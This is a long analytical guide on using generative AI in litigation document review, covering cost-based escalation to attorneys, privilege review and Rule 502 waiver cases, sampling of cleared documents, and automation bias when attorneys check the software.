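A version of this rule goes back to work by Chow in 1970. In 2017, Oard and colleagues used illustrative costs of $5 for reading a document and $2,000 for releasing a privileged one. At those costs, the threshold is a 0.25% chance that the document is privileged, so an attorney should read it even if the software estimates a 99.7% chance that it isn't. If the attorney would correct only 70% of the software's errors and never change a correct decision to a wrong one, the threshold rises to 0.36%.

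The decision to send a document to an attorney should depend as much on the cost of an error as on its probability. If sending the city an unneeded maintenance log costs $0.10, a 40% chance of that error has an expected cost of 4 cents, far less than the $1 cost of an attorney's reading. A rule based only on uncertainty would send the attorney the log but not the possibly privileged document.

Oard and colleagues compared these two approaches in their 2018 simulation on news stories. At the first specialist's prices, reading the most uncertain documents cost 47% more in total than their method, MINECORE, which ranks documents by expected savings. It also cost more than using no human readers ($106,000 against $94,000). The gap between the two methods was 10% at the second specialist's prices, and there was no gap at the third's because no reading was worthwhile. Part of the gap arose because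 the uncertainty method also didn't factor in prices when classifying the documents nobody read.

A threshold as low as 0.25% is hard to verify. Ten matching answers from the model can't replace an attorney's review of a random sample. For documents on which all ten runs answered "not privileged", an attorney would have to read about 1,200 chosen at random, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.25%.

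Bachar and colleagues tested cost-based escalation with real language models, on social content rather than legal documents. In their text test, an entropy threshold sent 28% to 39% of cases to people for six of the seven models. A second program, which they trained on labeled examples to combine several signals, sent only 16% to 26%. For two of the models, the entropy threshold cost more than accepting every answer.

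Their savings look too large because the cost formula counts each caught error twice, first by removing it from the remaining losses and then by subtracting the avoided loss. For the model GPT-4o mini, the reported cost falls from $127 to $38 with the combined signals. Based on the published counts and prices, it would fall only to about $123 if each caught error counted once. A human check in that study also cost 64% as much as an error. In privilege review, reading a document costs far less than wrongly releasing one, so escalation is more likely to save money.

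### A simulation with three thresholds

The most direct test of such a rule in document review is *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*, by Sinha, Ranganathan and two colleagues, all at Google (2026). They created 5,000 synthetic documents, and two attorneys supplied the correct privilege labels. An agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps, used the language model GPT-4o to search and classify the documents. It produced ten answers for each document, and the document went to an attorney if the entropy of those answers exceeded a threshold.

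The table below shows the share of privileged documents that the process wrongly cleared for production. The last two columns show what each step down the table adds. They are calculated for a hypothetical collection of 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 are privileged, at a cost of $5 per reading.

| Threshold | Documents escalated | Privileged documents wrongly cleared | Extra readings per release prevented | Cost per release prevented |
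|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 0% | 8.3% | | |
| 0.7 | 12.4% | 5.1% | 39 | $194 |
| 0.5 | 23.7% | 3.2% | 59 | $297 |
| 0.3 | 47.9% | 1.7% | 161 | $807 |
| Attorneys read everything | 100% | 0.4% | 401 | $2,004 |

Reading more documents has diminishing returns. Reading the first 12.4% prevents 32 wrongful releases in the imagined collection, while reading the final 52.1% prevents 13. If a wrongful release costs $600, the figure the first specialist gave, the team should stop at the 0.5 threshold. At $100 it should escalate nothing, and at $1,000 it should lower the threshold to 0.3. Even at $2,000, reading every document isn't quite worth the cost.

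Choosing documents by entropy prevented 2.7 times as many wrongful releases as choosing the same number at random would have. If attorneys had read a random 23.7% of the documents, they would have wrongly cleared 0.4% of the privileged ones in that group, and the agent would have wrongly cleared 8.3% of the privileged ones in the rest. The combined rate would have been 0.237 × 0.4% + 0.763 × 8.3%, or about 6.4%. Choosing by entropy lowered the rate from the agent's 8.3% to 3.2%.

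### Problems with the simulation

The study is weak evidence for how well any of this would work in a real case. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic documents may lack the jargon and tangled email chains of real ones. The collection also had an unusually high share of privileged documents, roughly 2,000 or about 40%, judging by the width of the confidence intervals. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have replaced it, so the 8.3% may be a poor guide to current software.

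Sinha and colleagues estimate that the 0.5 threshold would save 76% of attorney hours. They call the risk "comparable" to that of full manual review, but at 3.2% it is eight times the manual figure of 0.4%. For 1,000 privileged documents, that means 32 wrongful releases instead of 4. The estimate of hours saved assumes that an escalated document takes no longer to read than an average one, although escalation is designed to select the hard ones.

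The paper's recall and risk figures are also inconsistent. It defines risk as the fraction of privileged documents that the process classified as producible. Without escalation, it reports a recall of 0.74. If that is recall for privileged documents, the agent missed 26% of them, yet the stated risk is 8.3%. The same mismatch appears in every row, down to full manual review, where the recall implies that 4% were missed but the stated risk is 0.4%. A different denominator wouldn't explain this, because the ratio between the two figures changes from row to row. Perhaps some missed documents went into a third category, such as nonresponsive, but the paper doesn't mention one.

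The thresholds are also hard to reconcile with the results. In bits, no split of ten answers has an entropy between 0.5 and 0.7, so those two thresholds should escalate the same documents, but the first escalated 23.7% and the second 12.4%. With natural logarithms and two possible labels, entropy can't exceed 0.69, so a threshold of 0.7 should escalate nothing. The results could make sense with natural logarithms and three or more labels, but the paper doesn't give the unit or the number of labels.

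The expected calibration error was 0.06, an average gap of 6 percentage points between predicted and actual accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this acceptable, but it is too coarse for the privilege cost rule, which needs to separate documents with a 0.25% chance of error from those with a 2% chance.

Escalation may not account for all of the result, because the agent also had automatic checks during its work and the study didn't test the two separately. Disagreement between runs probably finds errors better than chance does, but the study's percentages are not a sound basis for planning.

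### Agents that take several steps

An agent can make a mistake before it classifies any documents. Suppose Kestrel asks an agent to find all privileged documents about the seal and draft the privilege log. The agent first lists the lawyers involved, then searches for their names, reads the results, classifies them and writes the log. If the list omits an outside law firm, the agent never retrieves that firm's emails, so a rule for sending uncertain documents to an attorney cannot apply to them.

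Errors also accumulate. If each of eight steps has a 97% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all eight are right is 78%. In the simulation, the agent without escalation took 7.8 steps on average and made its first error around step three. By the time an attorney saw the final log, several later steps would have built on that error.

Thomson Reuters' *Ethical requirements* describes vendors adding points where people validate an agent's work in progress, but offers no data on where those points should be. Sinha and colleagues propose checks on the plan, on each step and on every action that changes something.

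**Approving the plan.** In their design, a program estimates the chance that the agent can carry out the request with the tools it has. If the chance is below 70%, the request goes to an attorney. This catches impossible tasks, but it can miss a search with an incomplete list of lawyers, because the agent can still carry out that search. Kestrel's attorney should therefore approve the plan, including the names, the date range, the folders and the actions the agent may take. This is worth the attorney's time because one approval covers thousands of documents.

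**Checking between steps.** Sinha and colleagues have the software estimate whether a proposed step improves the expected outcome by comparing it with the average of 20 simulated continuations. If the improvement is too small, the agent discards the step and tries again. Including the ten answers per document, this would take around five minutes a document if the requests ran one after another, or about six weeks for Kestrel's 12,000 selected documents. Running the requests in parallel cuts the time to 14 seconds a document.

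Attorneys can check the search with less work by using documents whose status they already know. If Kestrel's lawyer can name ten privileged emails about the seal, the agent should stop after its search and report whether it found all ten. If it missed any, someone should fix the search before the agent classifies anything. The agent should also link each summary to the original document, since an error in a summary can affect every later step.

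Before the agent changes anything, the software works out what the change would do and compares the result with a list of forbidden outcomes. The list Sinha and colleagues used forbids sending a document marked for attorneys' eyes only to anyone but attorneys, exporting restricted material without permission, and editing a privilege log after the production deadline. The software blocks these actions and refers them to an attorney.

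Such a list blocks only the actions its writers anticipated. If the agent has wrongly labeled a privileged email as producible, sending it to the city breaks none of the three rules. The design also lets the software reverse some outside actions, such as an upload, if a check fails afterward. That isn't enough for a production, because the city's attorneys may already have read the file by the time it is deleted. The software needs a pause point before anything leaves Kestrel's control. The attorney should approve an exact list of documents, and the approval should lapse if the list changes.

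### Running the queue

An escalated document has to reach the right person in time, and the reason for escalating it should determine who that person is. Bachar and colleagues let their models give two different answers for unclear cases, one for missing evidence and one for a gap in the rules. They propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using the others to revise the guidelines. Kestrel could apply the same distinction by having someone open the original file for an illegible chart, and by getting a ruling on a noise complaint that will cover hundreds of similar documents.

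| Reason for escalation | Who decides | Illustrative deadline |
|---|---|---|
| File the software couldn't read | First-pass reviewer, using the original file | Two working days |
| Foreign language | Reviewer who reads the language | Three working days |
| Split answers on relevance | Senior reviewer | Two working days |
| Protocol doesn't cover the document | Subject-matter expert | Same day, because other documents are waiting for the ruling |
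| Possible privilege | Privilege attorney | Before the next production |
| New type of document | Subject-matter expert, from a sample | Before the team relies on the software for that type |

The attorney needs the whole document, its attachments, the rest of the email thread, the reason for the escalation and the exact question to answer. A specific question, such as "Does this complaint connect the noise with the shaft or the seal?", takes less time to answer than an unexplained request to review the document. Sinha and colleagues would also show the attorney the agent's reasoning and suggested classifications. Displayed reasons can sway a reader, so the attorney should record a decision before looking at either.

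The number of documents sent also has to fit the attorney hours available. Suppose an attorney can decide 20 escalated documents an hour and has four hours a day for them, or 80 a day. If the rules send 120 a day, the backlog after ten working days is 400 documents, or five more days of work. The team should check this during the pilot, when it can still change the rules or find another attorney.

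The plan should state what happens to documents that nobody reads in time. A possibly privileged document should stay out of the production until an attorney has read it. A document with split answers on relevance shouldn't go into the null set just because its deadline passed. If holding documents back would make Kestrel miss a court deadline, the attorney in charge has to decide whether to add readers or ask for more time.

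Before adding readers, the team should check what is filling the queue. Often one ruling can settle many documents, or a fixed rule is catching a weekly newsletter because it has a lawyer's name in the footer. If the team still has to raise a threshold, an attorney should first read a random sample of about 100 documents that would no longer be escalated. The team can then use the sample's error rate and the cost rule to estimate what the change would cost. Attorneys should also read the queue in order of expected cost, highest first, with a maximum waiting time so that documents lower in the order still get read.

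If the share of escalated documents jumps, for example from 5% to 15% in a week, Kestrel may have loaded a new kind of file or someone may have changed the prompt.

### Escalation in real reviews

Sinner, Gabin and Yu (2025), in *Optimizing Document Review Using Generative AI and Technology-Assisted Review*, describe a review of 891,527 documents by their employer, the review company HaystackID. Fixed rules on file type and size excluded 142,915 documents, or 16%, from the generative tool. People read these only if they matched search terms.

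Ranking software then selected 54,380 of the remaining documents for the generative tool. People had to read 12,923 documents from the eligible set, mainly because the tool marked them borderline or failed to process them. If all 12,923 went through the tool, the escalation rate was about 24%.

The team had first tried to reduce the number of borderline documents by rewriting the prompt. On a test set of 126 documents, the new prompt produced a definite answer for 28 and left 98 borderline. Rewriting the prompt is worth trying before hiring readers, but it may leave most of the borderline documents unresolved.

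The project also shows how documents can drop out of a queue. Nobody read borderline or failed documents that the ranking software had scored below its cut-off. The company then validated its results on two groups, the documents the tool had marked relevant and those it had rejected or never received. These groups and the 12,923 documents that people read leave 18,584 eligible documents unaccounted for. Counsel had read some of these as test samples, and others were presumably the unread borderline documents, but the case study gives neither number. The reported recall of 96% doesn't cover any borderline documents that fell outside both groups.

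A case study published by Conventus Law shows a different choice. Ben Sexton of the review company JND eDiscovery describes a contract dispute in which file rules set aside 4,932 documents, about 2.4%, for other kinds of inspection. The tool classified the other 197,010. The client counted borderline documents as responsive, so doubt about relevance sent nothing to an attorney. That saves reading and protects recall, at the price of more unneeded documents in the production. (The case study altered some facts for confidentiality.)

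In the 1,600-document study, borderline and failed documents made up 24% of the sample, close to the HaystackID figure. A quarter of the documents is a reasonable first guess for the workload with this kind of tool. But all three projects used Relativity's aiR, and a different prompt or collection could change the share greatly.

None of these accounts reports how many errors escalation prevented. Sinner and colleagues treat every human decision as correct, so their figures can't show whether the reviewers improved on the tool. Kestrel could find out by repeating its pilot test on 200 randomly chosen escalated documents, with its subject-matter expert again supplying the right answers.

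## Deciding privilege before documents leave

Privilege review identifies the responsive documents that Kestrel may withhold because they contain confidential legal advice or material prepared for the lawsuit. Errors here are harder to reverse than errors about relevance, because the city's attorneys will still know what a document says after they return it.

### What the two protections cover

Attorney-client privilege exists so that people can speak candidly to their lawyers. The *Commentary on Protection of Privileged ESI* (2016), published by the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, lists four elements that most jurisdictions share: a communication, between privileged persons (broadly the client, the lawyer and those who assist them), in confidence, for the purpose of getting or giving legal help. An email from a Kestrel engineer asking the in-house lawyer whether the company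 must warn customers about the seal probably qualifies, but one asking her to approve a travel budget doesn't. The privilege covers what they said to each other but not the underlying facts, so Kestrel can't hide the date of a seal failure by telling a lawyer about it.

Work product is material that someone prepared because of a lawsuit, or because they reasonably expected one. It needn't involve a lawyer. An engineer's failure analysis can qualify if Kestrel commissioned it after the city threatened to sue. An opponent can obtain factual work product by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent, but an attorney's opinions and legal theories have almost complete protection. Sharing a privileged communication with an outsider generally ends the attorney-client privilege, but work product stays protected unless the disclosure reaches an adversary or makes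 it much more likely that an adversary will get the material.

Privilege rules also vary by state. Under Rule 501, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)*, state law governs privilege in a civil case when it also governs the claim. That may be true of the city's claim about the pumps. Most courts protect a company lawyer's communications with any employee about the matter on which the company wants advice. Illinois and a few other states protect only communications with upper management, so the engineer's question might not be privileged there. An attorney has to determine which rule applies before anyone configures the software.

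Privilege is harder for software to judge than relevance because it depends on who the people are and why they wrote. Cimplifi's *Relativity aiR for Privilege* (2025), a white paper promoting Relativity's privilege tool, points out that a draft can be privileged when in-house counsel shares it as part of legal advice, while an identical draft elsewhere is not. Older TAR also has fewer examples to learn from, since privileged documents are usually much rarer than relevant ones. Keywords are a weak guide too, because a term such as "counsel" can appear in a privileged document without being part of what makes it privileged, as *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* notes.

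### When a mistaken release loses the privilege

If Kestrel releases its lawyer's assessment of the case, the city learns what the lawyer thought. Kestrel may also waive the privilege and lose the right to keep the document out of this lawsuit and others. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a), the waiver extends to undisclosed documents on the same subject only if it was intentional and fairness requires considering them together with the released document.

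Under Rule 502(b), an accidental release doesn't waive the privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. The holder has to prove this, and two companies failed to do so in 2026.

*Privilege Waived Because Pre-Production Measures Were Not Shown to Be Reasonable* (Berman, 2026) describes a trade secrets case in which Wilson Aerospace sent Boeing 31,393 documents, about 2% of them privileged. Within a week, Boeing had identified 181 that looked privileged, mostly from folders named "Lawsuit" and "Lawsuit Research". Wilson eventually tried to recover 576. It said it had screened for attorneys' names, email addresses and law-firm domains, but wouldn't disclose the search terms. The court found that basic terms such as "attorney client" or "privilege" would have caught at least 82 of the documents, and held that Wilson had waived the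 privilege.

In the other case, an investment firm, Arena, gave federal prosecutors about 22,000 documents concerning a borrower, Max McDermott. Its counsel told the vendor to treat a document as not privileged if it contained a privilege term together with one of seven other terms, including "McDermott". The instruction was meant to release correspondence between the two sides, but it also released Arena's emails to its own lawyers about McDermott. More than 5,400 of the documents produced, or 24%, were privileged. In August 2026, Judge Subramanian held in *United States of America v. Max McDermott* that Arena had waived the privilege. Arena had taken some sensible precautions, but the judge read the rule as requiring steps that are reasonable when taken together.

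Arena's attorney had asked for a sample of 50 documents as a quality check. If someone had drawn those 50 at random, the chance of getting no privileged documents would have been about one in 900,000, so either nobody read them properly or the reader didn't recognize the privileged ones. A sample of 50 is too small to reliably catch a more ordinary error. If 1% of a production is privileged, a random 50 will include no privileged documents about 60% of the time. McDermott's expert, Maura Grossman, recommended sampling 2,400 documents from this production, which at that rate would include about 24 privileged ones.

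A low rate of accidental disclosure doesn't guarantee that a party keeps privilege. Grossman put the usual rate, with proper sampling and quality control, at well below 1% of the documents produced. But Subramanian cites earlier cases in which courts found waiver when the share was 1.2% of pages in one and about 200 of 70,000 documents, or 0.3%, in another. He treats the share as a sign of how careful the party was rather than a test in itself.

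### What a 502(d) order changes

A federal court can remove most of this uncertainty in advance. Under Rule 502(d), it may order that disclosures in the case don't waive privilege, and the order also applies in other federal and state proceedings. A private agreement between Kestrel and the city would bind only them. Either side can request the order, and the court can grant it without the other's consent.

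With an order in place, Kestrel can normally recover a document by giving notice, a procedure called clawback. Rule 26(b)(5)(B) then requires the city to return, sequester or destroy the document and to stop using it until any dispute is resolved. The city can usually object only that the document isn't privileged, according to The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Effective Use of Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d) Orders* (2021). In a Kansas case the commentary describes, the court refused to ask whether the producing party had taken reasonable steps. According to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*, a court also applied such an order for Amazon in 2025, although Amazon's opponents argued that it had meant to produce the documents.

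An attorney should check the wording and conditions of a Rule 502(d) order. If the order covers only "inadvertent" disclosures, the parties may still argue about whether the producing party took reasonable steps, and a minority of courts want the order to say expressly that Rule 502(b) doesn't apply. Wilson and Boeing had an agreed protective order against waiver, but it didn't help Wilson, which hadn't followed the order's procedure for recovering documents. McGuireWoods' *How Does a Rule 502(d) Order Work?* stresses that even under a typical 502(d) order, the producing party must still retrieve what it released.

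An order therefore lowers the cost of a mistaken release without removing it. Suppose a release costs Kestrel $600 on average, the first specialist's price in the study by Oard and colleagues, and that $400 of this, an invented share, comes from the risk of waiver. Kestrel has 1,000 messages copied to a lawyer, of which 1.5% are privileged. Reading them all costs $5,000 and prevents 15 mistaken releases. Without an order, preventing those releases saves $9,000, so the reading is worthwhile. With an order, each release costs only $200, so preventing them saves $3,000, which is less than the reading costs.

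If one of the 15 is the lawyer's trial plan, though, getting it back won't stop the city from preparing for that plan. Attorneys may also have an ethical duty to take reasonable care with a client's confidences, which the order doesn't remove. Kestrel should use the order to read fewer routine messages, but still check anything from its trial lawyers.

### Building the list of people

The software relies on attorneys to identify the lawyers. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), a law firm's account of using Relativity's tool in one antitrust case, explains that attorneys label each lawyer, law firm and outside party according to whether its presence on a message creates privilege, breaks it or makes no difference. They don't write a prompt. The labeling took one of the firm's attorneys nearly two weeks for about 500,000 documents.

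Some labels require legal judgment. Kestrel's in-house lawyer may also be its company secretary, in which case only some of her emails are legal advice. An outside laboratory may be assisting Kestrel's lawyers or working for a customer. A supplier that was a partner in 2021 may have been blaming Kestrel for the leaks by 2023, so one label may not fit the whole period.

The list will also be incomplete at first. In Relativity's *IntrepidX Cuts $46,800 in Privilege Review Costs*, a customer story, the process turned up 349 attorneys the case team hadn't known about. Epiq's *How to Handle Privilege When Producing Documents* recommends sending new names to outside counsel as reviewers find them, then rechecking documents the team has already cleared against any additions. Otherwise, documents reviewed in the first week would keep decisions based on an incomplete list.

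Mislabeling one person can affect hundreds of documents. Relativity's *Prioritize documents for review*, the tool's documentation as of May 2026, attributes missed privileged documents to lawyers labeled as neutral or as breaking privilege, and to alternative names not merged with the main entry. If Kestrel's outside lawyer sent 300 emails from a personal address, failing to merge that address with the lawyer's main entry could expose all 300. A senior attorney should approve every label that marks someone as breaking privilege, because a mistake there can release documents, whereas wrongly labeling someone as creating privilege mostly adds documents to read.

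### The first pass and the attorney's decisions

The tool then sorts the documents. Relativity says it designed the tool to favor recall, which means it flags too many documents, so attorneys have to confirm the flagged ones. They can organize their reading by the tool's categories.

| What the tool found | What the attorney decides |
|---|---|
| Strong signs of privilege in all or part of the document | Whether the advice is legal or business advice, and which parts to redact |
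| Borderline | Who wrote it and why, often by asking the client |
| A lawyer's name but no apparent legal advice | Whether an attachment or an earlier message contains advice |
| Legal language but no lawyer | Whether someone is passing on a lawyer's advice, or preparing for a lawsuit |

Relativity expects few documents in the last two groups to be privileged. An attorney still shouldn't release the last group unread, because the tool could easily put an engineer's failure analysis prepared for the lawsuit there. The attorney at Arnold & Porter found the categories very useful for deciding where to focus the reading but made little use of the tool's written reasons.

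The firm saved about 75% of the estimated cost of having people read every document. That figure comes from one practitioner's experience of one case, and nobody carried out the full review to compare. The account gives no error rate, so we can't tell whether the cheaper review was as accurate. Arnold & Porter warns that high per-document charges or extensive human checking could wipe out the saving on a large collection, and that the work on the list may not be worthwhile for a very small collection.

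### Sampling what the tool cleared

An attorney also has to read a random sample of the documents the tool cleared. If the attorney reads 1,000 of 10,500 cleared documents and finds nothing privileged, the group could still contain up to about 30 privileged documents, at 95% confidence.

It is also worth drawing a separate sample of cleared documents with a lawyer's name anywhere in the thread, because errors are more likely there. The team should count the errors in each sample separately, since including the targeted sample would inflate the overall error rate. Whenever the attorney finds a privileged document, someone should work out why the tool cleared it. If the cause was a wrong label, correcting it and running the tool again may find the other documents cleared by the same mistake.

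### Copies and email threads

The same email may exist in nine mailboxes, and withholding eight copies is useless if the ninth goes to the city. Software can group identical copies and flag any group with conflicting decisions. An attorney, not the software, should resolve each conflict, because a draft attached to a request for legal advice may be privileged when the copy in the engineering folder is not.

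Threads are harder to classify than single messages because privilege can vary within a thread. In Relativity's tool, if an early message contains legal advice and someone later forwards it to a person whose inclusion breaks privilege, the tool marks the whole thread as not privileged. That is a reasonable starting point for attorney-client privilege, but it could be wrong for work product, which can survive disclosure to a friendly outsider. If an outsider was on the first message but dropped off before the lawyer gave advice, the tool marks the whole thread as privileged, though Kestrel may still have to produce the first message and redact the rest. JD Supra's *The Next Step Is Now in Privilege Review* recommends tools that can make decisions for a message or branch as well as for a whole thread.

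### The log and the last screen

Kestrel must list what it withholds in a privilege log. In its 2016 commentary, The Sedona Conference complained that logs in complex cases can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars but rarely let the other side assess the privilege claims, so judges usually have to read the documents themselves. Software has made logs cheaper to write. For example, the tool in the IntrepidX story drafted 10,000 descriptions overnight.

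The attorney should compare each draft description with the four elements of the privilege, or with the requirements for work product. The city can't tell from "Email regarding legal matter" who sought advice from whom. "Email asking whether the seal defect must be reported" may reveal part of the advice. An entry that names no lawyer may be valid, but the attorney should be able to explain it. The attorney can also use this check to find unjustified claims before the city does.

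The last screen is a search of the exact files about to leave, including any late additions. It should cover phrases such as "attorney client", the lawyers' names in the address fields, and file and folder names such as "Complaint Draft", which appeared on Wilson's log. The search should also cover copies of any document on the privilege log. An attorney reads whatever it finds.

Every rule in this screen should hold documents back, so that a mistake in a rule only adds some reading. Arena's instruction cleared documents, and the mistake in it released thousands. If the team needs a rule that clears documents, an attorney should check a sample of what it clears before any documents are produced.

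### How accurate the software is

The most detailed recent measurements concern a different privilege, deliberative process, which lets US agencies withhold opinions and recommendations that officials expressed before a decision. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested language models on 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House papers, of which 1,291 were protected. They focused mainly on Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on an agency's own computers, so unreleased documents needn't go to an outside provider.

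With a one-line question, the small model found only 46% of the protected sentences. When Larooij and Graus made it reason in steps and gave it five examples of the kind it had got wrong, recall rose to 80% and precision was 54%. It missed about 260 protected sentences and wrongly flagged about 870 others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well with the one-line question (81% recall and 55% precision). At 80% recall, if the misses were independent, a document with three protected sentences would be fully redacted only about half the time.

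Adding a second model as a critic didn't help. In 1,538 cases, a third model chose the critic's answer over the first model's. By the published counts, 740 of those changes were right and 798 were wrong.

These rates may not carry over to Kestrel. The papers came from two officials, and stronger models exist. The models also judged each sentence without the surrounding document, which contains much of what decides attorney-client privilege.

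Relativity's *Fortune 100 Telecom Company Cuts Review Time by 80%* reports far better results on 93,000 real litigation documents, with 99% recall and 91% precision. The tool also reportedly found more than 5,000 privileged documents that contract reviewers had missed. But this is marketing, and it doesn't explain who decided which documents were privileged. The simulation by Sinha and colleagues used synthetic documents. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100 Document Responsiveness Test Model Price Did Not Predict Accuracy* notes that the advice on privilege in another vendor's test is based on relevance results. None of these sources gives an independently checked error rate for attorney-client privilege in real litigation, so Kestrel has to measure its own.

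### Comparing three ways to check

Suppose Kestrel runs the tool on the 12,000 documents its software selected, and 600 of them are privileged. The tool flags 1,500 documents, including 540 of the privileged ones, and clears the other 10,500, including the remaining 60 privileged ones. Forty of those 60 come from one outside law firm that someone labeled as neutral, and the other 20 have nothing in common.

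The attorney who reads the flagged documents wrongly clears 2% of the privileged ones and lets 5% of the unjustified claims stand. In the sampling plans, an attorney reads 1,000 randomly chosen cleared documents, notices the law firm and corrects its label. A second run then flags the rest of the firm's 40 documents. The error rates are invented, and the costs use the first specialist's prices: $5 to read a document, $600 for a release and $150 for an unjustified claim.

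| Plan | Documents read | Privileged documents released | Unjustified claims | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 60 | 960 | $180,000 |
| Read every flagged document | 1,500 | 71 | 48 | $57,000 |
| Sample the cleared documents | 1,000 | 18 | 960 | $160,000 |
| Do both | 2,540 | 30 | 48 | $38,000 |

More documents are released when an attorney reads the flagged ones than when no one does, because the attorney's review can only release flagged documents, not withhold others. The review is still worthwhile because it removes 912 unjustified privilege claims. To catch some of the 11 privileged documents the attorney wrongly clears, a second attorney could read the cleared documents that the tool had placed in its strongest category.

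The ranking depends on the prices used. With the second specialist's prices, all four plans cost within about $1,300 of each other. With the third's, sampling alone is cheapest, at $24,000 compared with $43,000 for doing both, because that specialist priced an unjustified privilege claim at $1. Kestrel still couldn't responsibly choose sampling alone, because it would mean claiming privilege over 1,500 documents that no attorney had read, most of them not privileged.

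Adding the sample to the reading of flagged documents prevents 41 releases for about $5,200. This avoids $24,600 in release costs without a 502(d) order, or $8,200 with one if the order cuts the cost of a release to $200. Most of the benefit comes from the shared cause, because if the 60 missed documents had nothing in common, the sample would catch only about six, and preventing those releases would save less than the reading costs even without an order. Kestrel can't know whether the missed documents share a cause until someone reads a sample. A sample of 1,000 documents has a 98% chance of including at least one of the law firm's 40, compared with 69% for a sample of 300.

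## Keeping the attorney's check independent of the software

An attorney's check of the software is useful only if the attorney decides independently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People with this bias may follow wrong advice or overlook problems that the software didn't flag. At Kestrel, a reviewer might confirm that an invoice for paint concerns the seal because the software selected it. A privilege attorney might skim past a paragraph of legal advice because the software cleared the email.

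### Starting from the answer or from the document

Suppose the software marks a nine-page service report as not responsive and explains that the report describes repainting a pump. A reviewer who reads that explanation first looks for the repainting, finds it on page two and may stop there. A reviewer who starts with the document has to read all nine pages before concluding that nothing in it concerns a seal failure, and on page nine the engineer mentions a worn seal.

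The risk is probably greatest for borderline documents. If a noise complaint could reasonably be coded either way, a reviewer who sees the software's answer has little reason to object to it.

Hiding the software's call on each document doesn't work in a filtered review, because people read only the documents the software selected and so know its call on all of them. To make the call less obvious, Kestrel could mix 3,000 documents from the null set in with the 12,000 selected ones, which would take another 43 to 75 hours of reading. If Kestrel chose them at random, they would also serve as a sample of the null set and should include about 68 responsive documents that the software missed.

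### The expert who changed his mind

In the Redgrave study, a generative tool found more of the documents an expert had marked responsive than a team of contract reviewers did. The expert had coded his sample blind. He then went back to 151 documents that he had marked not responsive and the tool had marked responsive, this time seeing the tool's reasons and citations. He changed ten to responsive and six others to borderline.

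Keeling, who led the study, thinks the tool helped the expert notice responsive material he had missed. He points out that the expert kept his original decision on most of the documents, which suggests the expert wasn't simply deferring to the tool. If all ten changes were right, the expert's first pass missed at least ten of 83 responsive documents, or 12%, and the tool's recall rises from 87.7% to 89%.

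Cameron raises the other possibility, that fluent, well-cited reasons persuaded the expert to abandon correct calls. He is also uneasy that the study recommends using the tool this way in practice, because doing so shows the tool's argument to the person who is supposed to be checking the tool.

The number of changes doesn't show which reading is correct. The expert would have made ten changes if he had been wrong on 12 of the 151 documents and had corrected ten of them because of the tool's reasons. He would also have made ten if he had been right on all 151 and had wrongly changed one call in 15 because of those reasons. A second expert who hadn't seen the tool's reasons could have decided the right answers, but the study didn't have one.

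The expert reconsidered only documents where changing his mind meant agreeing with the tool, so the test didn't show whether a good argument could also have persuaded him to reverse his responsive calls. It also didn't compare the results with simply rereading the documents. People change some of their calls on a second reading anyway, as the state archivist did when he coded the same documents twice.

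### An experiment that could separate the two readings

Cameron proposes running the test in both directions and placing an independent expert above the first. Researchers already have a standard procedure to build on, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the Judge-Advisor System. A person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision. For document review, the experiment could work like this:

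1. Several attorneys code the same documents without seeing any software output.
2. For a random half of the documents, each attorney simply rereads the document. For the other half, the attorney also reads a model's best argument against the attorney's own call, whatever that call was.
3. The attorneys make their final calls.
4. A panel of experts who have seen neither the arguments nor the attorneys' calls decides the right answers.

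If the arguments mainly help attorneys correct mistakes, attorneys will change many of the wrong calls and few of the right ones, perhaps 60% and 5%. If the arguments mainly persuade attorneys whether or not the original call was right, the two rates will be close together, perhaps 30% each. The documents that attorneys reread without seeing an argument show how many changes would have happened anyway.

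Finding enough mistakes is the main expense. If an attorney is wrong on 6% of the documents, a set must include about 830 documents to contain 50 wrong calls, and a panel of three would have to read them all.

Data from other fields gives some idea of what to expect. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalyzed more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People could tell good AI advice from bad, but not very well. When the advice contradicted their own judgment, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

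At those rates, Redgrave's expert would have changed at least 30 of his 151 calls, even if the tool had been wrong about every document. He changed ten, or 16 counting the borderline ones, so he was harder to sway than most of these people. That slightly favors Keeling's reading, but it doesn't show that the ten changes were right.

### What experiments on checking AI have found

The closest legal experiment is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, in which 66 law students checked debt collection files against legal requirements. Half of the students, chosen at random, saw an AI assistant's recommendations with quotations from the file. Their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher than the other students', and they took 25.9% less time.

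The assisted students were also 1 to 3 points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, and about 2 points less accurate on the seventh. The study didn't show that these differences were statistically significant. The overall gain should carry over best to questions whose answers a reader can quickly check. Each student took part for only four hours, so the gain is weak evidence about reviewers in their sixth week.

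On questions that require interpretation, suggestions can have a much larger effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 online workers labeled excerpts from community conversations by theme. In the main test, five people read each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the workers' labels included 40% of those that GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented the labels. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident.

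Nobody had established the right labels, so the workers may have improved by following GPT-4. But GPT-4 scored much higher when the answer key came from people who had seen its suggestions. Its average F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.79 against their labels and 0.47 against the unassisted labels, although GPT-4's own labels were the same. This is another reason to code test samples blind. It also means that more agreement between reviewers isn't reassuring if they all saw the same suggestion.

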